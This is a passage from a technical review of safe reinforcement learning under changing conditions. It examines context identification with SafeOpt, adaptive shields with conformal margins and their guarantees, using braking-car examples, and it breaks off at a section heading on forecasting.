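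*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* groups CASRL with methods that often focus on reward more than on safety while the context changes. The emphasis on reward doesn't fit CASRL, whose planner penalises every predicted violation, but Chen and colleagues never tested a change within an episode. The continual-learning paper compares its own method only with unconstrained agents and fixed constraints, not with CASRL. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) studies nearly the same problem as CASRL, with gravity, friction, mass and other quantities varying between episodes, but its six baseline algorithms don't include CASRL either. Those baselines receive the true hidden parameters as an input, while the paper's own method has to infer them. Chen and colleagues didn't compare CASRL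 with agents that know the conditions.

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) provides better evidence for the general idea that inferring the context isn't enough without a separate safety mechanism. It tested PEARL, a well-known method that infers the task from experience, on a simulated running robot with a speed limit and 30 target speeds, some above the limit. PEARL earned high returns but severely violated the limit. The paper's own method, which builds safety into its learning, kept violations near zero but earned less reward when the target speed was too high.

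CASRL can still be tested directly against newer methods because its code is public. baimingc's GitHub repository, *CASRL*, has a script for each of the two experiments and keeps the parameters in separate files. Running the scripts requires old versions of the software libraries and, for the feeding robot, a modified copy of the simulator.

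## Identifying a discrete context with a stated error rate

*Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (Baumann and Schön, 2024) derives a probability that the agent's estimate of the context is wrong, which CASRL does not give. It covers contexts that come in distinct kinds, such as a dry, wet or frozen road. The agent cannot measure the context directly, so it relies on evidence such as a camera image or a temperature reading when that evidence is clear enough. Otherwise it runs a cautious experiment to identify the context. Either way, it then passes the result to an existing safe-learning algorithm.

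### Safe exploration with Gaussian processes

That algorithm is SafeOpt. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to handle several safety requirements at once. SafeOpt tunes a controller's settings $a$ by experimenting on the real machine. Each experiment gives a noisy measurement of performance and of a safety margin $g(a)$, which must not fall below zero. The search starts from settings that the designer knows to be safe, which often perform poorly.

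A Gaussian process predicts the margin at settings the agent has not tried. For each one it gives a mean $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(a)$, which is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them. Apart from the initial settings, the agent may try only those with

$$\mu(a) - \beta\,\sigma(a) \ge 0, \qquad \beta = B + 4\sigma_{noise}\sqrt{\gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the most information that the measurements so far could have given, and $B$, the smoothness condition, is an upper limit on the function's norm in a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. This norm is larger for functions that take large values or vary quickly. If $B$ is valid, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true margin lies within $\beta\sigma$ of the mean at every setting throughout the search, so no experiment is unsafe. The agent tries the most uncertain permitted setting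 that could either be the best or enlarge the safe set. In one test, SafeOpt tuned a quadrotor's controller over 30 experiments without trying an unsafe setting, although the search range included settings certain to cause a crash.

Suppose the braking car uses SafeOpt to shorten its following distance at 15 m/s. The margin is the clear road left after an emergency stop. The car starts with a gap of 40 metres on a dry road and measures a margin of 23.6 metres. The model uses a standard deviation of 16 metres before any test, a Gaussian kernel with a length scale of 15 metres, negligible noise and $B = 2$. At a gap of just over 30 metres, it then predicts a margin of 19 metres, plus or minus 19. The car may therefore try 30.1 metres next, but nothing shorter.

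### What goes wrong when the agent confuses two contexts

On a wet road the car needs 32.8 metres to stop. If the agent mistakes the wet road for a dry one and tries the 30.1-metre gap, an emergency stop ends in a collision. The confidence interval is still correct for the dry road, but it does not apply to the wet road the car is now on.

The mistake can also do harm on later drives. If the agent records the dry-road measurement as wet-road data, its model of wet roads becomes too optimistic, and the agent may then choose an unsafe gap even when it correctly identifies the road as wet.

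Some contexts differ so much that nothing softens the effect of mistaking one for the other. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) includes a benchmark in which the context multiplies every action by 1 or −1, so the same command has opposite effects in the two contexts. A correction that steadies the machine in one context would push it further off balance in the other.

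Berkenkamp and colleagues had already added contexts to SafeOpt by making them an input to the Gaussian process. But they assumed that the agent knows the current context and always knows at least one setting that is safe in that context. Baumann and Schön no longer assume that the agent knows the context, but they keep a version of the assumption that it knows a safe setting.

### Identifying the context by experiment or by camera

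When the agent has no labelled images yet, it must identify the context by experiment. It runs a controller that is safe in every context and compares the resulting trajectory $X$ with a stored trajectory $X_c$ from each known context. The comparison uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD),

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,X_c) = \overline{k(X_i,X_j)} + \overline{k(X_{c,i},X_{c,j})} - 2\,\overline{k(X_i,X_{c,j})},$$

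where $k$ scores the similarity of two readings and the bars denote averages over all pairs. If readings from the two trajectories resemble each other as much as readings within each one do, the result is close to zero.

The usual error rates for this test hold only if the readings are independent, but a pendulum's position depends on where it was a moment ago. *A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems* (Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) solves this by keeping only readings far enough apart in time to be nearly independent, with the required spacing estimated from data. For people walking on a treadmill, the dependence had mostly gone after about five footsteps. By using the MMD to find the most similar labelled recording, the method identified whether a person was wearing a stiff knee brace with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for the better of two standard classifiers.

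There is a further difficulty. The test can show that two contexts differ, but no test on finite data can guarantee to detect an arbitrarily small difference. Baumann and Schön therefore count two conditions as separate contexts only if their MMD² exceeds

$$\eta = 4\sqrt{\frac{2K}{r}}\left(1 + \sqrt{2\ln\frac{2}{\delta_{MMD}}}\right),$$

where $r$ is the number of spaced readings, $K$ the highest possible similarity score and $\delta_{MMD}$ the tolerated error rate. The agent accepts a match when the measured value is below roughly half of $\eta$. With fewer readings, contexts must differ more to count as separate.

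Each identification also gives the agent a labelled image, and from these it trains a classifier. For a new image $y$, the classifier estimates the probability $\hat p_c(y)$ of each context from the labels of similar images. If all the labels are right, the error is at most

$$\varrho(y)\left(\sqrt{\Gamma} + \frac{1}{4\sqrt{n\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det(K_n+\bar\lambda I) - 2\ln\delta_{class}}\right)$$

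with probability at least $1-\delta_{class}$. The factor $\varrho(y)$ is small where the agent has seen many similar images, and $\Gamma$ limits how quickly the true probabilities can vary between images. The rest depends on the number of images $n$, their similarities $K_n$ and a smoothing constant $\lambda$, with $\bar\lambda = \max(1, n\lambda)$. Further terms allow for wrong labels.

The published bound appears to contain two errors. The ¼ should be ½, because a fair coin's 0-or-1 result already has a standard deviation of ½. One of the terms for wrong labels has a factor of $1-\delta_{MMD}$ where the derivation requires $\delta_{MMD}$. As printed, that factor would make the margin so wide that the classifier could never be trusted.

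The agent may act on an image only if the estimate minus its error margin exceeds a threshold $p_{safe}$. Otherwise it returns to the identification experiment. The margin depends on the particular image, unlike an average accuracy, so the agent can act on familiar images well before the classifier is reliable overall. The classifier still needs a lot of data. In a test on ten traffic signs, it was confident about only three after 10,000 training images, though it was right about all three.

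### A worked example with the brakes

A simpler calculation shows how evidence can bring the chance of misclassification below a limit. Suppose the road is equally likely to be dry or wet, and the car can tap its brakes lightly. A wheel slips on 60% of taps on a wet road and 20% on a dry one. The car keeps its 40-metre gap, which is safe on either surface, until the probability of a wet road falls below 1%.

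A tap without a slip is half as likely on a wet road as on a dry one (40% against 80%), so it halves the odds that the road is wet, while a slip triples them. After seven taps without a slip, the odds are 1 to 128, a probability of 0.8%, and the car may use its dry-road settings. If one tap causes a slip, the car needs nine taps without one, or ten in total. On a dry road, the car needs about 15 taps on average to reach this point.

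If the dry-road settings are safe with probability 99%, the drive is safe with probability at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. This assumes that the taps are independent and that the agent knows both slip rates. Baumann and Schön's agent has to learn such relationships from examples, so its guarantee has more terms.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem states that each experiment is safe with probability at least

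$$(1-\delta_{safe})\;p_{safe}\;(1-\delta_{class})(1-\delta_{MMD}).$$

The first factor covers SafeOpt's own errors when the context is right. The second is the minimum probability that the classifier's answer is correct, and the last two cover failures of the error margin and of the identifications behind its labels. If the agent has just identified the context by experiment, only the first and last factors apply. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

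1. The reward and safety functions have bounded norms, for which SafeOpt needs a valid limit $B$.
2. Each experiment returns measurements of both, with noise whose extreme values are no more likely than those of a bell curve (sub-Gaussian noise).
3. The agent starts with at least one setting that is safe in all contexts with probability at least $1-\delta_{safe}$.
4. Within each context, trajectories are statistically stable over time, and suitably spaced readings from two separate runs rarely differ by more than a set threshold.
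5. The true probability of each context varies smoothly with the image, with a known limit $\Gamma$.
6. Once the context is known, the image contains no further information about safety.

The derivation also assumes that the set of contexts is given and that any two of them differ by more than $\eta$. The context must stay the same from the time it is identified until the end of the experiment that follows.

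The proof multiplies SafeOpt's guarantee by the probability of identifying the *current* context correctly. This leaves a gap, because SafeOpt's guarantee also requires the agent to have assigned every earlier measurement to the right context. The Gaussian process that predicts safety doesn't account for wrong labels, although the classifier's error margin does. With a 1% error rate, 100 independent labels are all correct only 37% of the time.

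The smoothness condition is also hard to meet in practice. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive $B$ from what they know about a machine. In the car example, $B = 4$ would double the interval to plus or minus 38 metres and rule out the 30.1-metre gap. Fiedler and colleagues also found that SafeOpt implementations usually replace the proven $\beta$ with a constant such as 2, which voids the guarantee. Baumann and Schön kept the official code's settings, so this probably applies to their experiments too. Fiedler and colleagues propose instead assuming a limit on how steeply the margin can change, which is often easier to justify. For the car, this limit is obvious because each metre of gap adds exactly one metre of margin.

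Baumann and Schön later co-wrote *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), which addresses this problem by estimating the norm from data, using random functions generated to fit the measurements. Its safety proof no longer needs a known limit on the norm, but it assumes that the norms of the random functions and of the true function come from the same distribution. It's hard to see how an engineer with a single unknown function could check that.

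### The pendulum experiments

Baumann and Schön tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, in which a rotating arm must keep a hinged pole upright. Before each experiment, they used a random number generator to choose whether to attach one of two weights or none, and photographed the pole with a smartphone. SafeOpt tuned only how strongly the controller responded to the pole's angle. The pole never dropped, which would have counted as a failure, and every identification by experiment was correct.

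The camera probably contributed little to this result. Even with all 312 images, Baumann and Schön report confidence above 70% only for the second of the two weights. The identification experiments also used a chirp, a signal whose frequency changes over time. Such a signal fits poorly with the assumption that trajectories are statistically stable.

A comparison over 1,000 rounds with $p_{safe} = 0.8$ used a simulation with different pole masses and lengths, and with noisy readings of the weight's height instead of photographs.

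| Method | Failures in 1,000 rounds | Experiment time |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, ignoring the context | 55 | shortest |
| Identification before every round | 0 | twice as long |
| Classifier, with identification when unsure | 0 | slightly less than twice as long |

The experiment supports the method better than the theorem does. With $p_{safe} = 0.8$, the theorem's guarantee is at most 80% for rounds that rely on the classifier, even if every other error rate is zero. That would allow 200 failures in 1,000 such rounds, far more than SafeOpt had when it ignored the context.

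The guarantee for identification by experiment is weak here too. Baumann and Schön calculate that they would need about 350,000 data points to guarantee telling no weight and the first weight apart, but they collected 2,500. They consider 2,500 enough for the other two pairs. But they kept only every 50th reading for the comparison, so if the 2,500 are raw readings, 50 remain. In that case, with similarity scores between 0 and 1 and an error rate of 5%, the formula requires an MMD² of about 3, but MMD² cannot exceed 2.

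In another simulation with five weight heights, raising $p_{safe}$ from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced misclassifications but made the agent fall back on identification more often. The two closest heights differed by 0.125, only slightly more than the noise of 0.1, and the classifier rarely had high confidence in either.

### Contexts missing from the list

If no stored trajectory matches, the algorithm reports a new context. Baumann and Schön describe adding it to the list as straightforward. The bookkeeping is simple, but the safety argument has two weak points.

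The agent consults the classifier first, so it may never run the trajectory test. Black ice can look like a wet road, and a classifier trained without examples of ice may label it "wet" with high confidence. The braking example has the same flaw. If the wheels slip on nearly every tap on ice, five slips in a row raise the probability of "wet" to 99.6%, because the calculation has no third option. The car would then keep a gap suited to a wet road when it needs 115 metres to stop on ice.

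Identifying the context may also be unsafe, because the starting controller is guaranteed only for contexts on the list. On ice, the car is already too close when it taps its brakes at 40 metres. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) calls it unrealistic to expect one action to be safe in every context. Baumann and Schön say a controller that is safe in every context may perform very badly, and give the example of a robot that barely moves. Barely moving may work for a robot on a factory floor, but a car on a motorway can't simply stop. Berkenkamp and colleagues allow the agent to stop and ask an expert when it knows no safe setting, but it must first recognise that the context is new.

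*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023), published shortly before Baumann and Schön's paper, does not use a list. Its algorithm, ETSO, compares each result with the Gaussian process's prediction. If the two differ too much, it discards the old data, returns to a backup controller and starts exploring again. In simulations where a quadcopter's inner controller changed partway through each run, a version of SafeOpt that kept exploring crashed in all 50 runs, and ETSO in none. On real quadcopters, SafeOpt crashed in two of ten runs and ETSO never did, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

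ETSO still needs a backup controller that is safe in every condition. It also detects a change only from the result of an experiment, so its safety proof assumes that the settings in use when conditions change will not cause a failure before it can react. For example, a car following at 30.1 metres when the rain starts does not meet that assumption if its first experiment in the wet is an emergency stop.

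## Filtering actions with an adaptive shield

A shield checks every action just before the agent takes it, whereas Baumann and Schön's agent identifies the context once and relies on that answer for a whole experiment. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025) give the shield a model that adjusts to hidden quantities such as mass and friction. These quantities can take any value in a range, so the method needs no list of contexts. They first released the paper as *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* and revised it in January 2026.

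The setting is again a hidden-parameter MDP in which each episode has its own fixed parameters. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot comes too close to an obstacle or leaves its permitted area, and 0 otherwise. The agent should maximize reward while keeping the long-run share of unsafe steps at or below a limit $\delta$.

### Dynamics as a weighted sum

The model is a *function encoder*. For each setting of the hidden parameters, the dynamics are a function that turns a state and an action into a next state. The encoder approximates all of these functions with the same building blocks:

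$$\hat s' = \sum_{j=1}^{k} b_j\, g_j(s,a).$$

The basis functions $g_j$ are neural networks that stay the same in every condition, while the weights $b_j$ vary. *Function Encoders* (2025) divides the work into an offline and an online phase. Offline, a training algorithm adjusts the networks until weighted sums of them reproduce data from many conditions. Online, the agent leaves the networks alone and finds the weights that best fit its own transitions by least squares:

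$$b = G^{-1}c, \qquad G_{ij} = \langle g_i, g_j\rangle, \qquad c_i = \langle f, g_i\rangle.$$

Here $f$ is the true dynamics, and the angle brackets denote the average product of two functions over the recorded transitions. The matrix $G$ has only $k$ rows and columns, so the calculation still takes little compute as data accumulates. For their navigation robots, Kwon and colleagues trained three basis functions on 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, collected by an already trained policy. The agent's policy receives the weights as extra inputs, so it can also adapt to the conditions.

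For the braking car, one basis function may be enough. Let $g$ be the speed lost in a tenth of a second on a surface with a friction coefficient of 1, which is 0.98 m/s under full braking and zero while cruising. The weight $b$ is then the friction coefficient. If the car loses 0.33, 0.36 and 0.34 m/s in three full-braking readings, least squares gives $b = 0.35$, which indicates a wet road. If the car has only cruised, every product is zero and the formula has no unique answer.

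The method's behaviour outside the training range depends on how the parameters enter the dynamics. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) shows that an encoder that can represent every training function can also represent any weighted sum of them. Full braking on ice is 0.1 times $g$, so the car could predict it without having seen ice. Partial braking is harder to predict because tyres on ice can't slow the car by more than about 1 m/s², so commands for 1 and 2 m/s² have almost the same effect. On dry and wet roads, doubling a gentle brake command doubles the deceleration. The same is true of any weighted sum of the dry and wet responses, so none can reproduce the response on ice.

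### A penalty for risky actions during training

The shield usually looks only one step ahead, so Kwon and colleagues also train the policy to stay out of trouble. They add $\alpha Q_{safe}$ to the value of each action, where

$$Q_{safe}(s,a) = -\,\frac{\int_{B(a)} \pi(x \mid s,b)\,Q_C(s,x)\,dx}{V_C(s)+\epsilon}.$$

$Q_C(s,x)$ is the expected total discounted cost after action $x$, $V_C(s)$ is the average of $Q_C(s,x)$ over the policy's actions, $B(a)$ is a small neighbourhood of $a$, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The fraction is the share of the expected future cost that comes from actions close to $a$, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Kwon and colleagues wanted this fixed scale because the usual alternative, subtracting a multiple of the cost and adjusting the multiplier during training, was sensitive to how fast the multiplier changes.

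They prove that, among policies that never incur any cost, the one with the highest reward is still the best under the penalty, because $Q_{safe}$ is zero everywhere for those policies.

For other policies, the penalty can be smaller for a more dangerous action if the policy rarely takes it, because the penalty includes the action's probability. In a simplified case with two actions, the policy brakes 99% of the time, with an expected future cost of 1, and accelerates 1% of the time, with an expected future cost of 10. Braking contributes 0.99 of the total of 1.09 and accelerating only 0.10. The penalty is therefore 0.91 for braking and 0.09 for accelerating, although accelerating is ten times as dangerous. Kwon and colleagues regard the small penalty on rare actions as useful encouragement to explore. The underlying algorithm still penalises cost directly, which should limit any harm from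 the small penalty.

The paper also derives a worst-case cost bound that tightens as $\alpha$ grows. The derivation replaces the penalty with $-Q_C/(V_C+\epsilon)$, which is a different penalty because it leaves out the probability. The bound is also very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a typical limit of 0.01 on the size of each policy update, the part that doesn't depend on $\alpha$ is about 140,000, even though the total discounted cost can't exceed 100.

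### What the shield does at each step

The shield needs a function $\nu$ that is positive when the agent is safe and changes no faster than a known rate $L_\nu$. For obstacle avoidance, $\nu$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required distance, and $L_\nu$ is 1. At each step the shield does the following:

1. It computes $\nu$ for the current state. If $\nu$ exceeds $L_\nu\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is more than the robot can move in one step, the policy's action goes ahead unchecked.
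2. Otherwise, it draws $N$ candidate actions from the policy.
3. It predicts the next state for each candidate with the function encoder.
4. It gives each candidate the score $\nu(\text{predicted state}) - 2L_\nu\Gamma_t$, where $\Gamma_t$ is a margin for prediction error. The factor of 2 allows for errors in the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacle.
5. It picks at random among the $k$ highest-scoring candidates with positive scores. If no score is positive, it takes the candidate with the highest score.

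Suppose three candidates have predicted clearances of 10, 6 and 2 cm beyond the required distance, and $\Gamma_t$ is 2 cm. Their scores are 6, 2 and −2 cm, so the first two pass. If $\Gamma_t$ is 6 cm, all three fail, and the shield selects the first one anyway.

The margin $\Gamma_t$ has less influence on behaviour than its place in the method suggests, because it is the same for every candidate and so never changes their order. If $k$ is 1, the shield chooses the same action whatever the margin is. With a larger $k$, a wider margin only removes the lower-ranked candidates from the draw.

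The pre-check saves computation, but its derivation accounts only for the robot's own movement. An obstacle moving towards the robot could make the pre-check fail unless $\Delta$ also covers the obstacle's movement.

One step is also too short for anything with momentum. CASRL's 20-step horizon has the same problem, but less severely. With steps of a tenth of a second, the pre-check would let a car at 15 m/s take any action until the gap was little more than 1.5 metres. The shield can look further ahead, but Kwon and colleagues typically use one or two steps because prediction errors build up. For longer-term safety they rely on the training penalty, which provides no guarantee.

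### Margins from past errors

The margin comes from *conformal prediction*, a way to set error margins from past prediction errors. In the ordinary version, the agent sorts its last $t$ errors from smallest to largest and sets $\Gamma$ to the one in position $\lceil (t+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$. With 100 past errors and $\delta = 0.02$, that is the 99th smallest. If the past errors and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks. It exceeds the margin only if it ranks 100th or 101st, which happens with probability 2/101, or just under 2%. This holds however inaccurate the model is, because larger past errors produce a wider margin.

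The 2% miss rate is an average over all the sets of 100 errors the agent might have collected. A set with unusually small errors gives a margin that is too narrow for the rest of the episode. Even when errors are independent and come from a fixed distribution, about 9% of all sets of 100 lead to a true miss rate above 4%.

A robot's errors aren't exchangeable, since each state grows out of the last one and the robot moves into new surroundings. A change in conditions is worse still. If a car's model has only small errors on a dry road, it gets a narrow margin, and the first readings in the rain will fall far outside it. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a correction that Kwon and colleagues adopt. The agent replaces the fixed $\delta$ in the calculation with a working value $\delta_t$, which it updates after every prediction:

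$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \eta(\delta - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't, and $\eta$ is a step size. A miss lowers $\delta_t$, which widens the next margin. With $\delta = 0.02$ and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0049 and a correct prediction raises it by 0.0001. One miss cancels 49 correct predictions, so $\delta_t$ stays level only if one prediction in 50 misses.

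If misses keep coming, $\delta_t$ falls below zero after five in a row. The margin is then infinite, which rules out further misses until $\delta_t$ has climbed back about 45 steps later. This keeps $\delta_t$ above $-\eta$, and the long-run guarantee follows by adding up the updates. Starting from $\delta_1 = \delta$, the number of misses in $T$ steps is at most

$$\delta T + \frac{\delta+\eta}{\eta}.$$

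In the example, the bound is five misses above the target number, however the conditions change, so it allows 23 misses over 900 steps instead of 18. Gibbs and Candès state a looser bound that also limits how far the number can fall below the target. The guarantee depends on the infinite margins. *When World Models Lie* (2026), a paper on safety analysis with learned models, states that the result holds only if the program doesn't clip the working value to keep the margin finite.

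### The bound on unsafe steps

The paper's main theorem assumes that at each step the prediction error stays within $\Gamma_t$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The long-run share of unsafe steps is then at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon(1-\delta),$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the average probability that no action passes the check.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. The true distance to the obstacle is at least the predicted distance minus the errors in the robot's and the obstacle's positions. If both errors are within $\Gamma_t$, an action with a positive score must be safe. So when some action passes, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most $\delta$. When none passes, the proof counts the step as unsafe. Averaging the two cases gives the bound $\delta(1-\bar\epsilon) + \bar\epsilon$.

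With $\delta = 0.02$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 0.069, or 69 unsafe steps in 1,000. Of these, 50 come from steps at which no action passes, so $\bar\epsilon$ matters more than the error rate the designer chooses. But the theorem requires only that $\bar\epsilon$ lie between 0 and 1, and at 1 the bound allows every step to be unsafe. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing $\bar\epsilon = 0$ would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

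The proof also assumes that the shield draws enough candidates to find a passing action whenever one exists. This holds in the limit as the number of candidates grows, because the policy gives every region of the action space some probability, but it can easily fail with few candidates. If the policy would choose a passing action 5% of the time, ten draws contain none about 60% of the time.

### Does the adaptive margin meet the theorem's assumption?

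The proof as printed has a gap because the theorem requires a 98% probability of coverage at every step, but adaptive conformal prediction controls only the average coverage over many steps. Gibbs and Candès write that their result on average coverage "provides no information about the marginal coverage frequency at a single time step".

A simpler argument, which needs no assumption about single steps, closes most of this gap for the long-run share of unsafe steps. If the pre-check is valid, every unsafe step is either a miss or a step at which no candidate passed, so the share of unsafe steps can't exceed the sum of those two shares. Adaptive conformal prediction limits the share of misses to about $\delta$ in the long run. The total is therefore at most about $\delta + \bar\epsilon$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is now the share of steps at which no *sampled* action passed. In the example, this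 bound is 70 unsafe steps in 1,000 instead of 69.

However, this moves much of the risk into $\bar\epsilon$. While the margin is infinite, no action can pass. Five misses in a row near an obstacle could lead to about 45 steps at which the shield can only return its best-scoring candidate, and all 45 would count towards $\bar\epsilon$. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) handles this case better. Its filter also sets an infinite margin after repeated misses, but it then switches to a separate policy designed for safety. An infinite margin is useful only if the agent has such a policy to switch to, and that policy must be safe under the new conditions.

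A long-run average also does not show when the misses happen. In one of Kwon and colleagues' tasks, the pre-check failed at 15.5% of steps, so the shield was active at only 155 steps in an episode of 1,000. If 20 misses were spread evenly across the episode, only about three would occur while the shield was active. If all 20 occurred during those 155 steps, the miss rate there would be 13%. Misses may be more likely at those steps because the shield, like CASRL's planner, tends to pick options that the model overrates.

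Gibbs and Candès do have a result about single steps, but it assumes that conditions change only slightly, that the changes follow a particular model and that the algorithm has been running for a long time. Even if conditions don't change at all, the result for the simplest case limits the typical gap between the true and intended miss rates only to about 5 percentage points with a step size of 0.005, which isn't much help for a target of 2%. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) drops several of these assumptions, but its bound applies to coverage only if the miss rate varies smoothly with the working value.

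Some of this fluctuation comes from controlling the average so tightly. With a perfect 2% margin, the number of misses in 1,000 independent steps would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. An algorithm that keeps the number within a fixed distance of its target must sometimes use the wrong margin to correct the count. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that this harm begins at a sharp threshold. If the permitted error in the average shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, an algorithm can do as well in stable conditions as ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor. The update with a constant step size enforces a tighter limit, of order $1/T$, and its coverage keeps fluctuating even when the data are independent and their distribution doesn't change.

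Designers can instead shrink the step size over time. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that this version also has long-run coverage on any sequence of data. The margin can then settle when conditions are stable, but small steps make the agent slower to react when the road turns wet.

Coverage is also weakest at the start. In every episode, the shield applies no conformal margin for the first 100 steps, while Kwon and colleagues' agent collects the errors needed to set one. The theorem applies to an infinitely long run, in which 100 steps make no difference. In an episode of 1,000 steps, however, they are a tenth of the total, and they come when the agent knows least about the new conditions. *Neural Barriers* (2026), which combines conformal margins with a different kind of safety controller, also reports that coverage fell short at the beginning of its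 experiments and recovered later.

### Tests on simulated robots

Kwon and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. Two robots, Point and Car, each had to reach a goal among obstacles, press buttons, push an object and drive in circles within a boundary. At the start of each episode, the simulator multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. In the out-of-distribution test, the factors were between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5. They trained each method for 2 million steps with three random seeds and a cost limit of zero, then ran each trained policy for 100 test episodes. The conformal error rate was 2%.

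The new method ran on top of one of the six baselines, RCPO, which subtracts a cost penalty from the reward and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. Unlike the baselines, the new method did not receive the true factors.

Varying the environment's parameters made the tasks harder even when the algorithms received the true values as inputs. In a separate comparison with the Point robot, Kwon and colleagues trained six algorithms with fixed parameters and again with varying ones. With varying parameters, the combined return fell from 25.87 to 16.49 and the cost rose from 18.0 to 38.41.

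In the out-of-distribution test, the combination of training penalty and shield came close to the best trade-off in every task, with high returns and few violations. Two baselines, CPO and Sauté, also had few violations but earned less reward, and the others varied widely. In three of the four tasks, the test added two hazards as well as changing the physics, so the results don't separate the effect of new dynamics from that of the extra hazards. In the circle task, the test used only the high damping values because low ones made the simulator unstable.

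The function encoder seems to be a strength of the method. On 200 out-of-distribution episodes, it predicted the next state about as accurately as two models that received the true parameters. A transformer, which had to infer the conditions from 100 transitions, was less stable and gave worse results when combined with the same shield. The method also achieved a better trade-off than RCPO given the true parameters on a simulated running robot with a speed limit and 14 hidden parameters, including the lengths of its body parts.

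The shield's contribution is less clear. Kwon and colleagues varied the number of candidate actions between 5 and 50, with the training penalty at full strength. The table shows the share of unsafe steps in those experiments.

| Task | RCPO alone | With penalty and shield |
|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 2.50% | 1.96–2.34% |
| Point, button | 1.69% | 1.58–2.43% |
| Point, push | 0.63% | 0.51–0.90% |
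| Point, circle | 2.47% | 1.38–2.16% |
| Car, goal | 2.23% | 1.84–2.65% |
| Car, button | 1.89% | 1.52–1.99% |
| Car, push | 0.60% | 0.50–0.86% |
| Car, circle | 1.58% | 1.28–1.88% |

The full method had fewer violations than RCPO at every number of candidates in only two of the eight tasks. RCPO alone had a violation rate below 2% in five tasks, so a rate near 2% is weak evidence that the shield works as the theorem describes. Adding candidates didn't reliably reduce violations, although the proof depends on having many. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to large prediction errors, which can give an unsafe action a high score.

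With another base algorithm, PPO-Lag, adding the shield to the penalty reduced violations at the end of training in two tasks and increased them in three, whatever the number of candidates. The other three tasks had mixed results. The penalty alone cut violations from 13.38% to 2.15% of steps in the Point robot's circle task. With only three seeds, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

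The shield at least takes little time to run. The pre-check failed at 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task. An episode took 2.5 to 4.7 seconds with RCPO and 2.6 to 6.5 seconds with the full method, an increase of 5% to 45%. The pre-check failure rates also cap the share of unsafe steps, because a step that passes a valid pre-check is safe whatever the agent does. But a cap of 29% is of little practical use, and the rate at which no candidate action passes would be a much better measure of how far the guarantee holds.

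Kwon and colleagues list three limitations: the guarantee requires a cost function of a particular form, the function encoder needs data collected in advance, and all the tests were in simulation. They also warn that users may trust the guarantee too much when the training data covers extreme dynamics poorly, and recommend using the shield as one of several layers of protection.

Two members of the team later tried a similar shield on simulated diabetes patients. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) found that policies that met their safety constraints in training often broke them with new patients, whose bodies respond differently to insulin. Their shield also uses a weighted sum of learned basis functions, fitted to each patient, but with fixed clinical margins instead of conformal ones. It penalises actions that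 could take blood glucose below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit. The shield improved safety across eight algorithms, three types of diabetes treatment and three age groups. It raised the time patients spent in the healthy glucose range by 13–14% with strong baselines such as PPO-Lag and CPO.

If glucose drops below 60 mg/dL, this shield falls back to blocking all insulin and giving the patient carbohydrates, whatever the model predicts. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, it turns off the predictive check and lets the policy's action through, because small prediction errors in that range had caused repeated, unnecessary corrections.

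## Forecasting the context to set constraints in advance

Kwon and colleagues' shields adapt their predictions to each robot or patient but enforce a fixed limit set by the designer. Tomashevskiy's methods change the limit itself and are meant to do so before conditions change. His January 2026 survey sorts existing methods by how they stay safe through a change. Passive methods keep to familiar conditions, reactive ones update after the change, "quick" ones such as CASRL infer the current context, and proactive ones forecast the next context. He placed only one method in the proactive group and knew of none that treated the speed of adjustment as a safety constraint. In two preprints from the same year, LILAC+ (May) and FC-Goal (September), he tries to fill these gaps.

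Advance warning matters because adjusting takes time. Suppose the braking car follows another at 15 m/s with a gap of 20 metres, and it needs 33 metres on a wet road. If it drops back at 2 m/s, opening the extra 13 metres takes 6.5 seconds. If it waits until the rain starts, it is too close for those 6.5 seconds. With a correct forecast, it can open the gap before the rain starts.

### Three constraints from one forecast

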